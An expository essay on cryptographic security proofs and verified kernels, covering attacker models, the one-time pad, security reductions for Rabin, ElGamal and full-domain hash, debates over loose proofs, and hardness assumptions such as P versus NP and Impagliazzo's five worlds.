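# Security proofs against attackers of any skill: cryptographic reductions and verified kernels

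## What a security proof says about attackers

A security proof is a mathematical argument that a system keeps a stated property, such as the secrecy of a message, against every attacker of a stated kind. Cryptographers have written such proofs for encryption and signature schemes since the early 1980s. Proofs about operating systems go back further, but they mostly concerned idealised designs until 2009. That year, a team in Sydney finished a proof for the C code of seL4, a small kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart).

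Most confidence in computer security comes from people trying to break systems and failing. A company hires testers, or runs a fuzzer (a program that feeds another program huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes), and repairs the flaws they find. Each test covers only one attempt by one attacker. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) points out that a break shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the absence of known breaks is equally consistent with a secure system and an undiscovered flaw. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which is very weak evidence that the password is good.

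Running more tests adds only limited assurance. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Fuzzing therefore gives assurance only if the software in use never reaches a state that it did not reach under test. Murray and van Oorschot's *BP* (2018) considers the chance of that vanishingly small for any non-trivial program. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes flaws that the AI company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, found in widely used software. One had been in FFmpeg, which encodes and decodes video, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had hit five million times. Another had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Earlier reviewers and tests had missed flaws that a more capable attacker could find.

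A proof can cover every possible input instead of a sample. Suppose a program reads entry i of a 100-entry table only after checking that i is at least 0 and less than 100. One line of reasoning shows that, no matter who chose i or why, the read stays inside the table for all 2^32 values that i might take, including values that no tester would think of.

Cryptographers want that indifference because the attacker acts after the designer has finished. Goldreich (2019) makes this point in *On the Foundations of Cryptography* and adds that the attacker will look for exactly the attacks the designer did not envision. Goldreich concludes that assumptions about an attacker's strategy make little sense, and that only assumptions about computing ability can be justified.

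### The form of the claim

Nearly every security proof has the same shape:

*For every attacker in class C: if assumptions H hold and the system behaves as model M, then property P holds.*

Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives almost the same formula, in which each letter has a separate role, and stresses that the properties, model and assumptions are all explicit.

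C is a set of attackers, usually all those with a certain amount of computing power. It might contain every procedure that finishes within 2^80 steps, or every possible procedure with no limit on steps. Membership doesn't depend on how clever or experienced an attacker is, so C includes methods that nobody has invented yet.

H holds the unproved mathematical beliefs that the argument needs, for instance that no feasible algorithm factors large numbers. Some proofs need none.

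M is a mathematical description of the system and of the attacker's contact with it, meaning which messages the attacker sees and which inputs the attacker may supply. That contact and the limits in C make up the attacker model, the description of what an attacker can see, do and compute. The edge of M is called the model boundary, and the proof covers nothing beyond it. Much of what lies beyond it must still work correctly. The processor must execute instructions as its manual describes, and if the proof concerns source code, the compiler must translate that code faithfully. Engineers call the parts that must work correctly but that the proof does not cover the trusted computing base, and they try to keep it small. Klein, Murray and colleagues, in *Provable Security*, describe an seL4-based network router in which the software that had to be trusted, apart from the kernel, came to under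 1,500 lines, while a million or more lines of older code ran beside it and did not have to be trusted.

P is the property proved. For a program, it is usually a specification, a mathematical statement of what the system should do. A proof that code meets its specification does not show that the specification is any good. Klein and colleagues note that the seL4 correctness proof establishes that the code follows the specification, but that a further proof is needed to show that the specification enforces a given security property.

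A security proof depends on more conditions than a newcomer would guess. Murray and van Oorschot sort them by who, if anyone, can enforce them. An operator can enforce some, such as the requirement in one seL4 proof that device interrupts stay switched off. Others concern the attacker's abilities, which no operator controls, or the world, such as the premise that hardware performs to its specification. They warn of a moral hazard, because someone stuck on a proof can always complete it by assuming the attacker has fewer abilities.

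They also distinguish three meanings of "secure": withstanding the attacks that happen over some period, withstanding all possible attacks, or withstanding all attacks feasible for someone with specified powers of computation and observation. Proofs provide the third kind of security, but the public tends to think they provide the second. In February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 near words like "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's FAQ explains why its proofs don't guarantee this.

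No attack can refute a sound security proof, because the proof is about a model of the system. Proofs about software normally assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Rowhammer attacks violate this assumption by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells to change bits in the target cell. An attacker can therefore use Rowhammer to break a verified system even though the theorem remains true. People have to measure and inspect the real machine to determine whether it matches the model.

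### Two families of proof

Cryptographic proofs are mostly security reductions. Take a protocol that encrypts with RSA, a widely used public-key scheme. Inverting RSA means recovering x from the public numbers n and e and the remainder of x^e on division by n. An attacker might find a way to break the protocol without inverting RSA. To rule this out, the designer proves that any efficient attack on the protocol would yield an efficient method for inverting RSA, so if no such method exists, no efficient attack does either. Damgård, in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, traces this approach to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. He prefers the name "security reduction" to "provable security" because nobody knows how to prove that RSA, or any other concrete problem of the kind required, is hard.

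A reduction of this sort must limit the attacker's computing power. An RSA public key determines the private key, so an attacker with unlimited time could try candidates until one matched. Class C therefore contains only attackers whose computations count as feasible, and under H, the underlying problem is not feasible to solve.

Program proofs usually set no such limit. The model consists of the system's possible states and the steps between them. The prover shows that a property P holds at the start, and that no step from a state where P holds leads to a state where it fails. P then holds after any number of steps in any order. The attacker's only role in the proof is to choose the next step. However long a hostile program computes before making a request of the kernel, it must make one of the requests in the model, and the proof covers them all. Klein and colleagues can therefore assume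 that untrusted components will do "anything in their power to subvert the system" without having to prove anything about those components' code, which might include a whole copy of Linux.

A security proof covers only attackers limited to what its model contains. Murray and van Oorschot examine a proof by Khakpour and colleagues that one program on an ARM processor cannot obtain another's data. The processor model describes each instruction by its effects on registers, memory and a few other pieces of state, and it has no clock. An attacker in this model has unlimited computing power but cannot tell how long anything takes.

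### The one-time pad

Claude Shannon proved the secrecy of the one-time pad in the 1940s. His proof places no limit on the attacker's computing power, relies on no hardness assumption, and is simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose a client sends a broker one of four instructions, each encoded in two bits: 00 for hold, 01 for sell, 10 for cancel and 11 for buy. They have already agreed on a secret two-bit key, chosen by tossing a fair coin twice. To encrypt, the client compares the message and key bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the message is 11 and the key is 01, the client sends 10. The broker repeats the operation on 10 with the same key and gets 11 back.

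An eavesdropper who intercepts 10 and has unlimited computing power can try every key:

| Key tried | Message it gives |
|---|---|
| 00 | 10 (cancel) |
| 01 | 11 (buy) |
| 10 | 00 (hold) |
| 11 | 01 (sell) |

Every instruction appears exactly once and the four keys were equally likely, so the chance of seeing 10 on the wire was 1/4 whatever the client sent. Suppose the eavesdropper already thought, from reading the news, that "buy" was 70% likely. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability is (0.7 × 1/4) ÷ (1/4) = 0.7. The ciphertext contains no information about the instruction, so no amount of computation can help the eavesdropper. The same argument works for a message of any length, provided the key is equally long.

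In the general form, C is every attacker without restriction, H is empty, and P is the statement that interception does not change the odds. The guarantee depends entirely on the conditions in M: the key is uniformly random, only the two parties have it, they use it once, and the attacker sees only the ciphertext.

If the client reuses the key 01 the next day to send "sell", which is encoded as 01, the ciphertext is 00. The eavesdropper combines the two ciphertexts, 10 and 00, and gets 10. The key cancels out, so combining the two original messages also gives 10. Only four of the sixteen possible pairs of instructions remain, and an eavesdropper who learns from the market that the client bought on the first day can tell that the client sold on the second. A thief who copies the key can simply decrypt both messages. Neither case contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the key is never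 reused and that nobody else has it.

Soviet intelligence made the reuse mistake on a large scale. Its clerks used a codebook to turn telegrams into groups of digits, then added random digits from a one-time pad. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) recounts that in early 1942 the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pad pages and bound them into separate pads. American analysts found the duplication in 1943 and over the following decades read portions of more than 2,900 telegrams. The work took great skill, and after 37 years they still could not read some passages. The same analysts could not read any telegrams encrypted with pads that had not been duplicated.

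During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted messages with one-time keys on tape, using a Bell mixing device called the 131-B2. According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, a Bell researcher noticed that an oscilloscope across the laboratory jumped each time the machine stepped, and that he could read the message from the jumps. The Army doubted that this mattered in the field, so Bell's engineers set up about 80 feet from an Army cipher centre in New York, recorded for an hour, and within three or four hours produced about 75% of the text. Information that leaks this way, through a system's physical behaviour or timing instead of its intended outputs, is called a side channel. The attack would work even if the keys were perfectly random and no tape was reused, because the attacker received something besides the ciphertext.

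### Four places where a guarantee can fail

A guarantee of this form can fail in its logic, in a hardness assumption, in its specification or at the model boundary.

If the logic contains an error, P does not follow from the premises. People mostly write and check cryptographic proofs by hand, and Böhme notes that the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have collected incorrect ones. A proof-checking program makes these errors much less likely, but the checker then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

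The one-time pad's security proof doesn't assume that any problem is hard to solve, but few people use the pad because its secret key must be as long as all the messages it will ever encrypt. Practical ciphers stretch a short key into a long string that looks random. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every short key, so secrecy depends on the belief that no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power can tell the string from a truly random one. If someone finds a way to do so, the proof remains valid but no longer shows that the cipher is secure.

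A specification fails when P is true but is not what the users needed. Suppose someone on the wire between client and broker flips the first bit of the ciphertext, turning 10 into 00. The broker decrypts it with key 01 and reads 01, which means sell, when the client had sent buy. Secrecy held, because the attacker never learned either instruction, but the specification did not require messages to arrive unaltered.

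The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, defeat the table check described earlier. Like the reused pads and the humming mixer, they are a failure at the model boundary. The processor predicts that i will pass the check and reads beyond the table before the check is complete. It then discards the result, but the read leaves traces in its cache, a small fast memory whose state others can detect by timing.

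Sorting failures this way takes some judgement. Böhme treats Spectre as a missing property that nobody had known to require of seL4, while Murray and van Oorschot use it as an example of a model that leaves out part of the processor. Murray and van Oorschot's reading seems better for a proof whose model has no clock or cache, since nobody could have stated the missing property in that model.

Skill didn't help attackers against the intact pad, but it helped them a great deal against the duplicated ones. So for any proved system, we should ask in which of these four places an attacker's skill can matter. It clearly matters for hardness assumptions, because H is a claim about what nobody can feasibly compute, and a cleverer attacker might prove it false. The other three are less clear. A slip in a proof, a forgotten property or a radiating relay is there whether or not a skilled attacker looks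 for it, but somebody has to notice it. Herley observes that a wrong assumption about what attackers cannot do comes to light only when somebody sees a successful attack, so the defenders may be the last to know.

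## How a security reduction works

By the late 1970s cryptographers had public-key ciphers that nobody could break, but they had not agreed on what breaking one would mean. Mihir Bellare, a cryptographer in San Diego, says in the Communications of the ACM article *Proofs Probable* that people had looked at ciphers for 2,000 years without seriously asking that question. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali took it up as graduate students at Berkeley.

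When Goldwasser and Micali published *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), designers were content if nobody could recover a message from its ciphertext. The paper raised two objections. A function that is hard to reverse on random numbers might be easy to reverse on English sentences, which are far from random. It might also hide the message as a whole but reveal parts of it. For example, suppose someone publishes the remainder of g^x on division by p, where p is a large prime and g is a suitable number. Finding x is believed to be hard, but anyone can tell whether x is odd or even, because x is even exactly when the remainder is a square modulo p, which can be tested quickly. Partial leaks mattered to Goldwasser and Micali because they wanted to play poker over the telephone with encrypted cards, and leaking one card's suit would spoil the game.

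*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) instead requires that anything an attacker can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext could also be computed efficiently without the ciphertext. This is Shannon's condition for the one-time pad with a limit on the attacker's computing power. To meet it, Goldwasser and Micali made encryption random, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. They proved that any successful attack on their scheme would yield an efficient way to decide whether a number is a square modulo n when the factors of n are secret. Gauss had discussed that problem in 1801, and nobody had an efficient method for solving it.

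### A box that takes square roots

Both papers explain the idea with an earlier result by Michael Rabin that can be worked through by hand. Rabin's cipher encrypts a message m as the remainder when m² is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Suppose someone has a box that takes any square modulo n and returns one of its square roots.

Let n be 77. The owner picks a number at random, say 10, squares it to get 100, and gives the box the remainder after division by 77, which is 23. Modulo 77, 23 has four square roots: 10, 67, 32 and 45. The box receives only 23, so its answer can't depend on which root the owner started from, and half the time it returns 32 or 45. If it returns 45, the owner subtracts 10 to get 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, a prime factor of n. The same steps work for a number hundreds of digits long, and they take two attempts on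 average. Anyone with such a box can therefore factor n, so if factoring is hard, nobody has one.

Goldwasser and Micali called the attacker's algorithm a "magic box", since the argument depends only on its output. They also noticed that the argument doesn't cover a box that recovers only genuine messages, such as English text. If the owner feeds this box the square of a random number, none of the roots is English and the box returns nothing. If the owner feeds it the square of an English message, it returns the message the owner already had. The box would let an attacker read everyone's mail, which is what real attackers want, but it wouldn't help factor n. Rabin's theorem is still correct, because it covers only attackers who can decrypt random numbers.

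### Games and advantage

A definition of security therefore has to come before any proof. The usual form is a game between an attacker and a challenger, who stands for the honest users. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, sets out the game for public-key encryption:

1. The challenger generates a public key and a private key, and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages, m0 and m1.
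3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Cryptographers call this a chosen-plaintext attack, because the attacker chooses the messages and can use the public key to encrypt anything else. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance between 1/2 and its probability of guessing correctly. An attacker that is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1, and so does one that is wrong 60% of the time, since reversing every guess would make it right 60% of the time. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible.

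Letting the attacker choose the messages addresses both 1982 objections. If the scheme leaks the suit of a card, the attacker can win by submitting the ace of spades and the ace of hearts. If it is weak on English sentences, the attacker can submit two of them. Any public-key scheme that always encrypts a message the same way fails, because the attacker can encrypt m0 and check whether the result matches the ciphertext it received.

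In a security reduction, the prover assumes that some attacker wins the game with advantage ε. The prover then writes a program, the solver, that receives an instance of a problem believed to be hard. The solver plays the challenger's part, runs the attacker as a subroutine, and converts the attacker's guess into an answer to the problem. Finally, the prover has to show that the attacker's success carries over to the solver.

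### ElGamal encryption, in full

Taher ElGamal's encryption scheme, published in 1985, has one of the shortest reductions of any scheme in use. The scheme uses a group, here the set of powers of one number, the generator g. For example, the powers of 2, taken as remainders after division by 23, run 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1 and then repeat. Multiplying any two of these eleven numbers and taking the remainder gives a number in the same set. In general, the group has q members, where q is prime.

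The receiver picks a random secret x and publishes g^x. To send a message m, which must be a member of the group, the sender picks a fresh random y and computes the mask (g^x)^y = g^(xy). The sender transmits g^y and the product of the mask and m. The receiver raises g^y to the power x to get the same mask, then divides the product by it to recover m.

In the small group, if x = 6, the public key is 2^6 = 18. To send m = 3 with y = 4, the sender computes 2^4 = 16 and the mask 18^4 = 4, then transmits 16 and 3 · 4 = 12. The receiver computes the mask as 16^6 = 4 and divides 12 by 4 to get 3.

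An eavesdropper sees g^x and g^y but not the mask. The decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell a genuine triple (g^x, g^y, g^(xy)) from a random one (g^x, g^y, g^z), where z is chosen independently of x and y. In the small group, checking all eleven powers shows that (18, 16, 4) is genuine and (18, 16, 13) is not. Groups in real use have around 2^256 members, too many to check this way. An algorithm for this problem outputs 1 or 0, and its advantage is the difference between its probability of outputting 1 on a genuine triple and on a random one.

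Now suppose an attacker wins the encryption game against ElGamal with advantage ε. The solver receives a triple (u, v, w) without knowing whether it is genuine, and proceeds as follows:

1. It gives the attacker u as the public key.
2. The attacker returns two messages, m0 and m1.
3. The solver tosses a coin to choose one of them, multiplies it by w, and gives the attacker v and the product as the ciphertext.
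4. The attacker guesses. The solver outputs 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The solver has used its whole challenge in the game, with u as the public key, v as the first half of the ciphertext and w as the mask. It never obtains x or y and doesn't need them.

If the triple is genuine, w is g^(xy), exactly the mask that an honest sender would have used. The attacker is then playing the real game, so it guesses correctly, and the solver outputs 1, with probability 1/2 + ε. (If the attacker tends to be wrong, the probability is 1/2 − ε, and the argument runs the same way.)

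If the triple is random, w is equally likely to be any member of the group, whatever u and v are. Whichever message the solver chose, each possible product comes from exactly one value of w, so all products are equally likely. This is the one-time pad again, with multiplication in place of the comparison of bits. The attacker therefore has no information about the coin, so the solver outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

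The solver's advantage is the difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 in the two cases, (1/2 + ε) − 1/2 = ε. For example, if an attacker is right 60% of the time, the solver outputs 1 on 60% of genuine triples and 50% of random ones. The solver takes barely longer than the attacker because it adds only a coin toss, a multiplication and a comparison. So if no feasible algorithm has an advantage above 2^-100 against the Diffie-Hellman problem, no feasible attacker can exceed that advantage against ElGamal in this game. Nowak (2007) checked the proof by computer in *A Framework for Game-Based Security Proofs*.

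When w is not a proper mask, which never happens in real use, the attacker has no information about the coin, so any rule it follows is right half the time. This is true even if the attacker is clever enough to notice this and reacts by guessing at random or always answering "m0".

The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker works. The solver only needs the attacker to return two messages and then a guess, within a certain time and with a certain success rate. In the proof, a more skilled attacker differs only in having a larger ε or a shorter running time. Either one makes the solver better at the Diffie-Hellman problem by the same amount, so within this game, any way of attacking ElGamal gives an equally good way of solving that problem.

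The proof depends on details of the game, such as the rule that messages must belong to the group. The number 5 is not among the eleven powers of 2, and multiplying 5 by a member of the group always gives a non-member. An attacker who could submit 3 and 5 would win every time by checking whether the second half of the ciphertext was in the group. Shoup describes a variant for ordinary strings of bits, which masks the message with a hash (a scrambled, fixed-length digest) of g^(xy). Its proof changes the game in two steps, first replacing g^(xy) with a random member of the group and then replacing the hash with random bits. Each step needs its own assumption, and the attacker's advantage is at most the sum of the two solvers' advantages. Longer proofs use more of these steps.

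The solver also couldn't answer decryption requests from the attacker, because it doesn't know x. ElGamal is insecure in a stronger game where the attacker can request the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge. The attacker multiplies the second half of the challenge by a known group element, requests the decryption of the result, and divides the answer by that element to recover the message.

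### What a proof says about one key size

Shoup's formal definitions are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as keys grow without limit. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length, and an advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below one divided by any polynomial in the key length. This is convenient for theory, but the keys people use have a finite length.

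The Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits by repeated squaring modulo n, shows that an asymptotic security proof can guarantee nothing for an n of practical size. The generator is asymptotically secure when the number of bits it outputs per squaring grows with the logarithm of the length of n. Some readers took this to mean that it could output 9 bits per squaring for a 768-bit n. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, put those values into the best concrete bounds available. One bound guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was below a huge negative number, and the other only against attackers who finish in a tiny fraction of a single step.

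Concrete security avoids this by stating running times and success probabilities in the theorem. *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1996) calls a problem (t, ε)-secure if no algorithm running for time t solves it with probability greater than ε. A reduction is then a formula that converts the values of t and ε for the problem into values for the scheme. The reduction is tight if the two sets of values are about the same, as they are for ElGamal, and loose if the guarantee for the scheme is much weaker.

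### Full-domain hash

Bellare and Rogaway illustrated a loose reduction with their own signature scheme, RSA full-domain hash. To sign a message, the signer hashes it to a number h, which can be anywhere in the range of the RSA function, then uses the private key to find the number s whose e-th power leaves remainder h when divided by N. Anyone can check the signature by raising s to the power e. The proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised public table of random numbers that people can look up only one entry at a time.

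In the game, the attacker receives the public key, looks up hash values, and obtains signatures on messages of its choice. It wins by producing a valid signature on some other message. Blind guessing practically never works, so the attacker's advantage is its probability of forging a signature.

The solver must find the e-th root of a target number y modulo N. To run the attacker, it must supply signatures without the private key, but it controls the hash table. When the attacker looks up a message, the solver picks a random r and returns r^e mod N as the hash. This value looks as random as any other, and r is a valid signature on the message, which the solver can supply if the attacker requests it.

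If the solver did this every time, it could sign every message, but a forgery would only give it a root it already had. So at one lookup, picked at random beforehand, it answers with y itself. If the attacker then forges a signature on that message, the forgery is the root of y. A forgery on any other message is useless to the solver. Because the attacker may forge a signature on any message it has looked up, the solver succeeds only about once for every q_hash + q_sig forgeries, where q_hash is the number of lookups and q_sig the number of signatures. Bellare and Rogaway's bound on the probability of forgery is therefore the probability of inverting RSA multiplied by q_hash + q_sig + 1.

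Coron, in *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash*, improved this in 2000 by planting the target y in many hash answers. At each lookup, Coron's solver answers r^e with probability p, as before, and can sign the message. Otherwise it answers y × r^e. It can't sign that message, but if the attacker forges a signature s on it, then s divided by r is the root of y. The solver succeeds if it can sign every message the attacker asks it to sign, which has probability at least p^q_sig, and the forgery is on a message where it planted y, which has probability 1 − p. The product of these is largest when p = 1 − 1/(q_sig + 1), where it is about 1/(2.718 × q_sig) and no longer depends on the number of hash lookups.

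That is a real gain, because an attacker computes hashes on its own machines and can do as many as it can afford, whereas a signer can refuse to sign more than 2^20 or 2^30 messages. Suppose that nobody can invert RSA with probability above 2^-128 in the time available, and that the attacker computes 2^60 hashes and obtains 2^30 signatures. Ignoring the solver's extra work of about one RSA encryption per lookup, this much remains proved:

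| Reduction | Factor lost | Proved limit on forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Bellare and Rogaway | about 2^60 | about 2^-68 |
| Coron | about 2^31.4 | about 2^-96.6 |
| Perfectly tight | 1 | 2^-128 |

In the usual shorthand, the first proof turns a 128-bit assumption into a 68-bit guarantee, and Coron's proof turns it into a 97-bit one. If the assumption were only 2^-61, as in Bellare and Rogaway's own example, the first proof would limit the probability of forgery to 1/2, which is too weak to be useful.

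A designer can make up for the loss with a longer key. Bellare and Rogaway calculated that full-domain hash would need a 3,447-bit modulus to match the guarantee of a tightly proved scheme at 1,024 bits. Signing time grows roughly with the cube of the modulus length, so each signature would take about 38 times as long. Coron's proof allows a smaller increase. For 80-bit security and 2^30 signatures, Kakvi and Kiltz, in *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*, give 2,432 bits, compared with 1,248 if the proof were tight.

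Bellare and Rogaway instead changed the scheme. In their probabilistic signature scheme, PSS, the signer mixes a fresh random seed into each message before hashing. The solver can then plant its target in every hash that the attacker looks up, and still sign any message by choosing a new seed and setting the resulting hash to a value it can sign. Nearly every forgery is useful to the solver, so the loss becomes a small added term instead of a multiplier. This term grows with the square of the number of queries, so it isn't always small enough to ignore. With the 128-bit seed and hash that they suggest as an illustration, their formula allows forgery with a probability of about 2% at 2^60 hashes. Getting the term below 2^-128 at the same number of hashes takes a seed and hash of about 250 bits each.

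In 2002 Coron argued that full-domain hash cannot have a tight proof, because any reduction from inverting RSA must lose a factor of about q_sig. Ten years later Kakvi and Kiltz found that his argument holds only if anyone can verify from the public key that each number has exactly one e-th root. Nobody knows how to do that efficiently for RSA with the usual small exponents.

They then gave a tight proof from a stronger assumption, Phi-Hiding, which is that nobody can efficiently tell a proper RSA key from a defective one under which any number that has a root has several. Their method resembles Rabin's. The solver prepares a root for every hash, so it can sign anything, and compares the attacker's forgery with the root it already has. The two must match if the key is proper but probably differ if it is defective, so any forgery helps the solver tell which kind of key it has. At the sizes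 people use, all known ways of breaking Phi-Hiding begin by factoring N. Full-domain hash therefore has a loose proof from the standard RSA assumption and a tight proof from a newer, stronger one.

### The dispute over loose proofs

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on cryptography, began a long critique of the field with *Another Look at “Provable Security”* (2004). Part of it concerns tightness. If a reduction loses a factor of 2^40, it guarantees only that attacking the scheme is at least 2^-40 times as hard as solving the problem. Anyone relying on the proof must choose a key long enough to compensate for that factor. In their 2019 survey, Koblitz and Menezes object that standards bodies generally set key sizes as if the proof were tight, and that the scheme is still described as provably secure.

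The usual reply is that a loose proof is not evidence of a weak scheme. Damgård points out that an undiscovered tight reduction may exist, so looseness doesn't show that longer keys are necessary. He accepts that a loose reduction doesn't help in choosing a key size, but he values it because it rules out efficient attacks that break the scheme without solving the hard problem. His example is Daniel Bleichenbacher's attack on an old version of PKCS#1, a standard for RSA encryption. Bleichenbacher decrypted messages by submitting altered ciphertexts and observing how the receiver responded, and his method did not help in inverting RSA. A scheme with that flaw could not have had even a loose reduction from RSA that covered such attacks.

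Full-domain hash fits Damgård's reply well. The scheme stayed the same while its reduction improved by a factor of several hundred million in 2000 and became tight, under a stronger assumption, in 2012. Even the critics never thought the scheme weak. According to Bernstein (2008), Koblitz and Menezes conjectured in 2004 that forging its signatures is no easier than inverting RSA, at least for attacks that would work with any hash function.

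Other cases support the objection. The designers of MQDSS, a signature scheme based on systems of quadratic equations, submitted it to the US standards institute NIST, which was looking for signatures that resist quantum computers. They gave an asymptotic reduction, then chose parameters for 128-bit security based on the fastest known attacks on the equations. In August 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in about 2^95 operations, about eight billion times fewer than intended. Their attack takes exponential time, so it doesn't contradict the reduction, but it does show a limit of Damgård's argument. An asymptotic reduction excludes shortcuts that run in polynomial time, but at a fixed key size a slower shortcut can still leave the scheme short of its security target.

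Koblitz and Menezes also describe schemes whose proofs cover a single user and lose a factor of n when n people use them. For several of these, including some for message authentication and disk encryption, known attacks break into one of the n accounts n times faster than the best known attack on a chosen account, so the looseness of the proof matches a real loss of security.

Tightness is a poor guide to design if followed mechanically. Koblitz and Menezes give an example from elliptic-curve cryptography. If all users share a curve, there is a tight proof that breaking into any one of their accounts is as hard as breaking into a specific account. No such proof is known if each user has a different curve, but Koblitz and Menezes think it absurd to conclude that sharing a curve is safer.

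The two sides disagree less about key sizes than their tone suggests, since Damgård concedes that a loose proof can't determine how long a key should be. A designer who ignores the factor lost in the reduction may well have chosen a long enough key. But the reason to believe it's long enough is then that the best known attacks are too slow at that length, which is evidence only about the attackers who have tried so far.

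## What hardness assumptions assert and how they are compared

The reduction for ElGamal replaces the assumption that nobody can break ElGamal with the assumption that nobody can solve the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem. The new assumption is also an unproved belief about what people can compute, and the reduction adds no evidence for it.

Moving trust from schemes to hard problems is still worthwhile, because there are far fewer problems than schemes. Each failed attempt to factor efficiently is some evidence for the security of every protocol that depends on factoring being hard, even if the mathematician who made the attempt has never heard of those protocols. Koblitz and Menezes report a remark by Brian Snow, formerly of the NSA, that security proofs also help adversaries by showing them which kinds of attack are not worth their resources.

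"Factoring is hard" is shorthand, since half of all whole numbers are even and so have 2 as an easily found factor. A usable hardness assumption specifies how to generate the instances, how much computation the solver may do and how often it may succeed. For example, one such assumption is that if someone multiplies two random 1,536-bit primes, no algorithm can recover them within 2^100 steps with a probability above one in a million.

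### P, NP and one-way functions

Nobody has proved an assumption of this kind, and a proof would also settle the best-known open question in computer science, which is whether every problem in NP is also in P. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, may take a long time to solve but only seconds to check (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

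One-way functions link computational hardness to cryptography. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute, but any efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has at most a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(x).

If P equalled NP, one-way functions would not exist. An attacker with an output y of any easily computed function f with 256-bit inputs could ask whether some input beginning with 0 gives y. This question is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed input by computing f, so it would have a fast answer. The attacker would fix the first bit accordingly, ask about the second, and after 256 questions have an input that gives y. So a proof that even one function is one-way would also prove that P differs from NP.

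The usual assumptions all imply that one-way functions exist. If factoring is hard, multiplying two primes is one-way. In public-key encryption, whatever problem it uses, the function that turns the random bits chosen during key generation into the public key is one-way, because anyone who could invert it would find random bits that lead to a working private key.

P versus NP was still unsettled in early December 2026. In October OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard NP problem called 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. This does not establish that P equals NP, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic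 version of the conjecture about circuits that only add and multiply. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95% after the October result, then raised it to 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to P versus NP, reports none in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, which discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem.

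Neither answer to the P versus NP question would settle whether today's schemes are secure. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at NIST, told Basu and Sabin that if P equals NP, almost all cryptography becomes breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. An algorithm with a running time of n^100 is polynomial but too slow to use. A proof that P differs from NP would also leave the question open, because cryptography needs much more than that.

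### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Russell Impagliazzo set out what cryptography needs beyond P ≠ NP. He described five possible worlds, and nobody has yet proved which one we live in.

| World | What is true there | Cryptography available |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly so in practice | Only schemes that need no hardness assumption, such as the one-time pad |
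| Heuristica | NP problems have hard instances, but random instances are easy | The same |
| Pessiland | Random instances can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | The same |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Encryption with a shared key, and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Nearly everything in current use |

Impagliazzo imagined a teacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve. In Heuristica such problems exist, but finding one would take the teacher about as long as solving it would take Gauss. In Pessiland the teacher can easily find one but can't show the class the answer. That rules out cryptography, because the owner of a public key must know the private key, which is the answer to the problem the public key poses. In Minicrypt the teacher can invent such a problem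 together with its answer. In Cryptomania the teacher and another pupil can talk in front of Gauss and still agree on a problem that they can answer and he can't.

A proof that P differs from NP would rule out only the strict form of Algorithmica. Heuristica and Pessiland would remain possible, and in both, no public-key scheme is secure and shared-key encryption is secure only if the key is as long as the messages.

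Getting from Minicrypt to Cryptomania also seems to need something new. Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that the usual kind of reduction, which uses a one-way function only by computing it, cannot build secret key agreement from one-way functions alone. Designers of public-key schemes therefore look for problems with extra mathematical structure, which an attacker may also be able to exploit.

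### Learning with errors

Factoring and Diffie-Hellman have such structure, and a large quantum computer could use it to solve both. Most of the replacements now in use, known as post-quantum cryptography, depend on learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005.

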